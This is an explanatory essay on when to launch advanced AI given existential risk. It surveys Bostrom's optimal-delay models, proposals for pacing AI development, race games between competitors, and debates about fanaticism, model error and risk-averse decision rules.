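| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

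Both very slow and very fast progress in safety research favor an early launch. When progress is slow, people die of ordinary causes faster than research can save them from AI. When it is fast, research soon removes most of the risk, so further waiting gains little. A long wait is best only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is very high. If the risk starts at 50%, Bostrom's formula gives no wait when progress is below about 2.3% a year, and at most ten years at any other rate.

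The best time to launch can be soon even if the risk is still high. In an online discussion of the paper, *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97% is "acceptable"*, a critic points out that if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year, the best time to launch is when it is still 32%. People alive today could then expect 774 more years on average. Waiting a century would reduce the risk to 0.3%, but more than nine in ten of them would have died by then, and their average would be about 150 years. Whether launching at 32% seems shocking or sensible depends almost entirely on whether the calculation leaves out everyone born later.

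Bostrom also varies what people care about. With a 50% starting risk and progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years in the basic model. It rises to 11.3 years if people discount future years at 3%, falls to 6.7 if life after success is also twice as good, and rises to 8.4 if extra years also matter less to people who already expect many. When progress is only 1% a year, the best delay varies much more, going from zero to 29 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years as the same changes are added.

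### A short pause late in development

The rate of progress in safety research may also change over time. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AI systems capable of superintelligence exist, because researchers can then examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and get its help. He expects progress to slow again as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for the next five years, and at 2% after that. Research therefore removes almost half of the risk in the first 16 months. At a constant 5% a year, that would take more than 12 years. The best pause is about four months if the starting risk is 5%, 16 months if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when one of the assumed phases ends, so their lengths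 depend on the assumed phases as much as on the starting risk.

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause before they use it widely. In one version of his model, developers would normally need another five years to reach the capability, and safety progress is 5% a year. A person who starts from a 50% risk would then do best to skip those five years, if that were possible, and pause for 16 months.

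Testing is another reason to pause, and it lets developers decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom models tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. Developers launch early after a run of passes and keep working after failures. In one scenario, tests raise the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the risk, but people are still better off on balance.

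Bostrom warns that pauses could go badly in practice. A government might impose one too early and use up public patience, drive the work to less careful countries or into military programs, or never lift the pause. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He is least worried about a leading developer using its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He sees leads of only a few months today.

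### Proposals to pace AI development

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies had to slow the growth in capabilities so that safety could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favorably, as Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

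The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published that August, offers four ways to do it:

- The government could temporarily ban improvements to the most advanced models.
- It could set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%.
- It could let companies use only older models, perhaps nine months old, to automate AI research.
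- It could cap the existential risk that each company creates, for example at 1% a month, and have outside assessors estimate that risk.

The group considers the cap the best option if assessors can estimate risk well enough. A fixed share of computing power slows development mostly in its early stages, while the group thinks extra time is worth most near the end, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with safety research. A cap also rewards a company for making its models safer without slowing down. But the cap depends on subjective estimates of risk, which companies would press assessors to lower and a hostile government could abuse.

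A cap of 1% still allows a high cumulative risk. If three companies each create a hazard of 1% a month for 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.54, or a 42% chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project calls the threshold "enormously high" and points out that US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours. It chose 1% because it thought a country that also had to stay ahead of China might not be able to reduce the risk much further.

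### A cap on risk and a deadline

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a government could promise both a cap on the monthly hazard and a limit on the delay. His model divides a developer's computing power among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge S, which reduces both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S)

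Each addition of 0.69 to S (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the hazard of every later model.

Gan takes most of his numbers from the AI Futures Project, which gave them as examples. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Careful regulation would lower that chance to about 40%. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so Gan allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. He sets the cap on hazard at 4.9% a month for three companies combined. From the drop in risk from 75% to 40%, he infers that a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This is the "fitted" productivity of safety research.

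At full speed, three quarters of the danger in this scenario falls in the last three months. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be about 57 times the cap, so researchers have to halve it 5.8 times to reach the cap. If all computing power went to safety at the fitted productivity, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fitted value, the developer cannot keep both promises under any policy.

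Gan's own policy, "learn-then-replay", keeps both if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted value. The developer puts all its computing power into safety for the first year, then follows the original 18-month development schedule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the same capabilities research takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed and fitted productivity.

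In exchange for this safety, customers receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. Better evidence about productivity would reduce the loss from keeping the promise.

| Lowest productivity the government must allow for | Can it promise both? | Five-year services lost | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 57% of the fitted value | No | | |
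| 57% to 69% | Unknown | | |
| 69% | Yes | 13% | 8% |
| 100% | Yes | 4.1% | 8% |

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan's fitted value comes from two invented probabilities and an assumption about how a pause produced the difference between them, and everything in the table depends on that value. If the true value is half as large, a developer that stays under the cap only by slowing down falls 25 months behind instead of 12, and if it is a quarter as large, 52 months behind.

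When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, the required productivities stayed the same because he lowered the cap in proportion. If the government kept the cap at 4.9% a month and the full-speed risk were 10%, the final model's state hazard would be about four times the cap, and roughly two halvings would bring it down to the cap. The cap alone doesn't keep the total risk low. A hazard that stayed at 4.9% a month for all 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk because its hazard reaches the cap only at the very end.

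### Early or late

Gan and Bostrom seem to disagree about when to pause. For a short pause, Gan's model gives the cumulative hazard that each month saves:

saving = monthly growth in safety knowledge × hazard still ahead − state hazard of the current model

At the start of the 18 months, a pause with the usual amount of safety research saves 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117 a month. The saving shrinks as development proceeds and turns negative just before month 16, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little of the danger is still to come.

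Bostrom reaches the opposite answer by assuming that a finished system poses no danger while researchers study it before launch, and that research on that system will be far more productive than earlier research. Gan tests part of the second assumption. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the first day to month nine. Pausing then lowers the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause that begins on the first day. In this scenario, pausing at all matters much more than the start date.

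If safety research produces nothing, most slowdowns raise the probability of catastrophe because they add months of state risk. Limiting capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power raises it by 5 percentage points, and forcing developers to do research with old models raises it by 17. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 5 points, because the early models are fairly safe and the extra computing power lets developers get through the dangerous stage faster afterwards. This result assumes that step risk doesn't grow faster than speed. If it does, the added step risk could cancel the benefit.

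### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow a race

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker. If several actors can each launch, the most impatient one sets the date for everyone. Suppose k is 20% and the starting risk is 50%, as before, and one government sees a 1% chance each year that a war destroys it. Under the rule m/(m + k), it launches after about 12 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to 4.8%. The rest of humanity, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, would have waited another 11 years, until the risk was 0.5%.

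Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of the catastrophe does not restrain everyone once a race is under way. Tan's model follows two competitors through time as the value of the prize changes, but a simpler game shows the mechanism. Whoever launches first gives up 10 and wins a prize of 100 if the launch goes well. The other gets nothing. A launch by either side has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both equally.

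| Loss to each side from a catastrophe | Launch first | Let the rival launch | Neither launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −240 | −300 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −2,940 | −3,000 | 0 |

In both rows, launching first is worth 60 more than letting the rival launch. Only the prize and the cost of launching affect this comparison, because each side loses the same amount in a catastrophe whoever causes it. Both sides would prefer that nobody launched.

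Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions under which competitors launch at an expected loss. In the simple game, a competitor who fears being second launches if the prize is worth more than about 14. With no rival, launching would be worthwhile only for a prize above 443 if the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, or above 4,300 if the loss is 10,000. The suicide region runs from about 14 to the no-rival threshold, so a worse catastrophe makes it larger.

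The size of the loss cancels out exactly only if the rival is certain to launch. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back for good if the first competitor does. With a loss of 1,000, racing is better only if the rival's chance of launching anyway is above 80%. With a loss of 10,000, that chance has to be above 98%. Even a small chance of mutual restraint therefore makes the size of the loss matter, and the larger the loss, the smaller the chance needed to make holding back the better choice.

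This may explain why Tan disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found in 2025 that both sides can stably choose caution if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, but once a race is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate. Inspections or a treaty could change that assumption. Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters will not slow the race because the winner would still take everything. Such disasters might slow it, however, if they convinced each side that the other had become more cautious.

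Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever launches an unsafe system liable for the damage, including damage to the other side. Nobody could collect compensation after an extinction, but Tan expects the threat of liability to deter unsafe launches because the same failures could also cause smaller disasters, after which courts could still award it. The second is to share the prize, and in the simple game neither side gains from launching first if the loser receives at least about 43% of it.

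### Competition between companies

Competitors in Tan's game choose when to launch, while those in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) choose how dangerous the launch will be. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk but slows the company down. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises.

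In their model, reaching artificial general intelligence has a positive expected value for the company that does it only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the companies keep racing even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. This is the same logic as Tan's cancellation, but it applies only when there are enough companies in the market.

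What a government should do about computing power also depends on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical number. Extra resources for every company always bring artificial general intelligence closer. Below the critical number, they can also make the outcome safer because companies spend some of them on safety, but above it they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated market and lower it in a crowded one. The economists also see a case for a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route and encourage private companies to slow down.

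They are more hopeful than Tan about a company that acts alone. If it can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Such a commitment is hard to make credible, but rules that bind every company solve that problem, so companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation while they continue to race. Amodei's appeal fits this explanation, but it would also fit sincere alarm, and the model provides no way to distinguish the two.

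Gan's results depend heavily on whether rivals respond, because his deadline represents the time they need to catch up. With 12 months of permitted delay, safety research has to be at least 57% as productive as the fitted value. That minimum rises to 72% if rivals keep racing and the leader can delay only six months, and falls to 41% if rivals slow down enough to allow 24 months.

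## Tiny probabilities, model error and the limits of expected value

Most of the calculations so far rank choices by expected value, which can lead to strange recommendations when a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous value. Some versions of the case for reducing existential risk depend on such recommendations, and critics often say that the case as a whole does, but other versions involve no tiny probabilities.

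### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet, which holds $100, and promises to return tomorrow with a quadrillion dollars. You think the chance of this happening is one in a trillion. The offer is then worth $1,000 in expectation, so you should hand over the wallet if you maximize expected value. If you are more doubtful, the stranger can promise more. This calculation treats every dollar as equally valuable, but the stranger could offer years of happy life instead. Bostrom published a similar story, "Pascal's Mugging", in 2009. The title refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies living as a believer.

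Fanaticism is philosophers' term for the view that such gambles are worth taking. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it as the view that, for any guaranteed good, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future, and expected value favors it even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) includes the negative version, in which, for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of an extreme enough disaster is worse.

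Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 693 swaps, the ticket has an even chance of working. After 50,000, it is good for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

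Every swap looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks much worse than the first. Any theory for ranking gambles must therefore have one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory prefers the last ticket, and so gives up a sure thing for an arbitrarily small chance of something bigger.
- A timid theory rejects some swap along the way, and so allows a slight drop in probability to outweigh any increase in the prize, however large.
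- A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but does not rank the last above the first.

Expected value is reckless unless there is an upper limit to how good things can be. A limit would block the mugger's argument, but it makes the theory timid, which has odd consequences. If wonderful civilizations in remote galaxies had already brought the universe close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here would hardly matter. But Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory must rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above every finite good.

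Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he finds the alternatives worse. He also distrusts the intuition against it, since people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. This is a good reason to doubt anyone's feeling that 1% is negligible, but a weaker reason to doubt the same feeling about one in 10¹⁰⁰.

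### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton proposes ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. His argument, as Wilkinson presents it, starts from a common defense of expected value: over enough repeated choices, a person's average result will almost certainly come close to the expected value. But a person has only one life, which is too short to repeat a one-in-a-trillion gamble often enough for that to happen.

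Wilkinson replies that moral choices are about how well the whole world goes, and that countless people are making them. If everyone takes long shots with high expected value, some will succeed. The reply works best for unrelated gambles. People who try to prevent the same AI catastrophe are all betting on one event, and humanity can go extinct only once, so the results cannot average out over repeated trials.

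A simple threshold has a technical problem, because one can divide any outcome into less probable ones. A 10% chance of catastrophe consists of many detailed scenarios, each of which might fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome then makes no difference. The theory is still timid, and somebody has to choose how much probability to ignore.

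### Two probabilities that people confuse

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) dismisses Pascal's mugging as irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of the chance of catastrophe. Even the median skeptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project put it at 0.12%, and few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. But someone deciding whether to donate needs to know the chance that the donation prevents the catastrophe.

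Shulman and Thornley's package of safety measures, most of them against pandemics, would cut risk by one in 400,000 per $1 billion. If the reduction is proportional to spending, $1 million would cut risk by one in 400 million. The table uses that rate for the grants.

| Decision | Probability that matters | Does it depend on tiny probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe, often put at 1% or more | No |
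| Whether to fund a $400 billion safety program | A cut of 0.1 percentage points | No, unless one ignores probabilities as large as 1 in 1,000 |
| Whether to make a $1 million grant to protect people alive today | 1 in 400 million | Yes, but the stakes are limited |
| Whether to make the same grant so that people can settle the galaxies | 1 in 400 million, times the chance that they would settle them | Yes, and the stakes are astronomical |

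The charge of fanaticism applies fully only to the last row. The third row resembles voting in a large election, where one vote is very unlikely to decide a result that affects millions.

The effect of a rule against tiny probabilities on the grant depends on how people apply it. If they apply it to the difference one grant makes, they will ignore a chance of one in 400 million. Yet 400,000 such grants would together cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so every donor would be ignoring a share of something worthwhile. If they instead apply tail discounting to how the world turns out, a 10% chance of catastrophe is far too high to ignore, and a grant that lowers it to 9.99999975% still counts. The second method seems better for judging a shared effort, though it would still exclude the settlement of galaxies for anyone who thinks that outcome sufficiently unlikely.

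### How far the longtermist case depends on them

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our choices on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests this view by comparing two uses of $1 million. One is public health, where the money saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is reducing existential risk, for instance through research on new pathogens.

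Tarsney deliberately makes the second option look weak. He assumes that if all of humanity spent 1,000 years working only on its survival, it could raise its chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labor, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or one in 50 trillion.

The benefit of reducing existential risk lasts until a later event cancels it. Another catastrophe might destroy humanity anyway, or another civilization might have taken humanity's place if it had died out. In a model where people spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk has a higher expected value than public health work if such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people never leave the solar system, the events have to be rarer than once every 83 million years.

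Uncertainty about the inputs strengthens the longtermist case. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that space will be settled and, if it is, a one-in-1,000 chance that canceling events happen only once in a million years. The grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Almost all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million chance that both assumptions are true, on top of the one in 50 trillion.

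Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism holds if one simply maximizes expected value, but may rest on joint probabilities of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic inputs, the relevant probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more. He has developed a theory that permits people to ignore some small probabilities, and he considers the choice borderline by its standards.

The result depends heavily on the grant's assumed effect. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in 400 million, Shulman and Thornley's average, instead of one in 50 trillion, the grant would do more expected good than public health spending even if humanity never settled space, as long as canceling events happened less often than about once every 670 years. But counting only people alive today, the grant would save 21 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on public health would save 333. A donor who ignores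 future generations should fund AI safety only if the grant is at least 16 times as effective as that average.

### When the calculation itself is wrong

A very small probability may also be too small to believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument for a risk estimate gives only a conditional probability, namely the risk if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

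P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose someone estimates the risk from AI at 0.1%, but the argument behind the estimate has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, nearly six times the original estimate. The table shows the total for different values of these inputs.

| Argument's estimate | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
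|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 0.59% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 5% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 95% | 30% | 5% | 68% |

When the original estimate is very low, most of the total comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the estimate ten times lower, as in the second row, hardly changes the result. The formula barely changes moderate estimates but lowers very high ones, so it is as much a problem for someone who is nearly certain of doom as for someone nearly certain of safety.

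Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. If an argument has a 97% chance of using an adequate theory, a 95% chance of applying it with an adequate model and a 98% chance of correct arithmetic, it has about a 90% chance of being sound. Arithmetic errors do occur in practice. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. Arguments about AI have no well-tested theory to start from, so a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems low for them.

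A second argument can reduce the problem, though it helps less if it shares an assumption with the first. If two independent arguments both give a probability of 0.1%, and each has a 10% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only 1% of the time, which gives the 0.15% in the fourth row.

The formula is not appropriate for every number in the debate. Thorstad's six premises gave a risk of 0.00002%. If that figure is only what his argument implies, allowing for a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5% risk if it is, would raise it to 0.5%. If the figure is his credence after allowing for mistakes, applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. The formula also requires a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails.

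Errors in estimating a grant's effect can change the sign of the result. Suppose a grant is calculated to lower the risk by one in 10 million. If there is a 10% chance that the calculation is wrong and the grant instead raises the risk by one in a million, perhaps by speeding up dangerous research, its expected effect is slightly harmful. Multiplying by the value of an astronomically large future also makes this expected harm larger.

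### Risk-averse rules

Some philosophers reject expected value because it treats a gamble and a sure thing as equally good when their averages match. The best-known alternative, Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, lets people give extra weight to bad outcomes. It replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as some outcome with a function R(p). If R(p) = p^1.5, a 50% chance of a prize counts as only 35%. In an example from Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), a birdwatcher with this attitude would rather see 36 new species for certain than take an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

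If extinction is the worst possible outcome, this rule favors caution. When success is worth twice as much as not building AI, expected value allows building it at an extinction risk of up to 50%, but the birdwatcher's attitude allows only 37%. At a 10% risk, a small reduction in the risk is also worth about 42% more under the birdwatcher's attitude than under expected value.

Pettigrew shows that the advice can reverse if some futures are worse than extinction. He compares donating to a fund that works for a long, happy future with donating to one that works for a painless end to humanity. The table below gives his numbers, which he calls speculative. The last two columns show the change in probability in units of one in 10 billion.

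| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy-future fund | Painless-end fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | About 99.9% | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

Expected value favors the first fund because it adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. With an exponent above 1.5, the risk-averse rule favors the second fund. Even at 1.5, the added chance of misery outweighs the added chance of happiness by more than 300 to one, because the rule gives very little weight to a best case with a one-in-a-million chance.

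The result depends heavily on the inputs. With these probabilities, an exponent of just 1.1 is enough to reverse the advice. But someone with an exponent of 1.5 would choose the happy-future fund if the long, happy future had a probability above 36%, or if they thought the fund lowered the chance of the miserable future by as much as the painless-end fund does. The second condition matters for AI because research on keeping systems under human control might prevent lasting misery as well as extinction. Pettigrew warns that safety research could also give bad actors ideas.

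Buchak herself has used the rule to argue for preventing extinction over improving the health of people alive today. Pettigrew then argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously when others could suffer, just as the leader of a roped climbing party should turn back if several members fear the next section. His later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, takes no position on whether to accept the conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it.

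Following the rule can lead to a worse result even in ordinary choices. Suppose the birdwatcher chooses between two reserves on two occasions. Each time, one reserve guarantees 49 species, and the other offers 100 or none, depending on whether the migration has started. Exactly one of the two risky reserves will have the 100 species, so visiting both guarantees seeing them. But if the birdwatcher applies the rule to each choice separately, they pick the safe reserve twice and see 98. Pettigrew answers that someone who knows about both choices in advance can plan for them together, but people making decisions about AI rarely know what choices will come next.

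### Rules for a range of probabilities

All these rules need a probability for each outcome, but the evidence may not justify an exact number. *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization*, from Rethink Priorities, discusses a donor who is unsure of the probabilities themselves. The donor could use a range, such as 1% to 40% for the risk from building advanced AI, without favoring any number within it.

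When a probability is given as a range, one rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case expected value. Suppose success is worth 1.25 times as much as not building. Building is worth between 0.75 and 1.24 times as much, so under this rule one should not build. But the rule can also exclude protective measures. If a $1 billion safety program might cut the risk by anything from zero to 0.1 percentage points, its worst case is a loss of $1 billion, so under the rule it should not be funded. If the smallest plausible cut is instead one in a million, the program saves at least 8,300 lives in expectation and, at $1 million per life, is worth funding at every point in the range.

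The drawback of this rule is that one end of the range alone determines the decision. Someone who widens the range out of modesty about what they know therefore gives more influence to the most extreme estimate they include.

A more permissive rule rejects an option only if another is better at every probability in the range. It also supports the program with the guaranteed minimum benefit, but it allows either choice about building AI and either choice about the program that might achieve nothing. It avoids false precision, but it does not settle a decision when the range crosses the threshold for that decision. A government could therefore approve an AI project and later ban it on the same evidence without breaking the rule.
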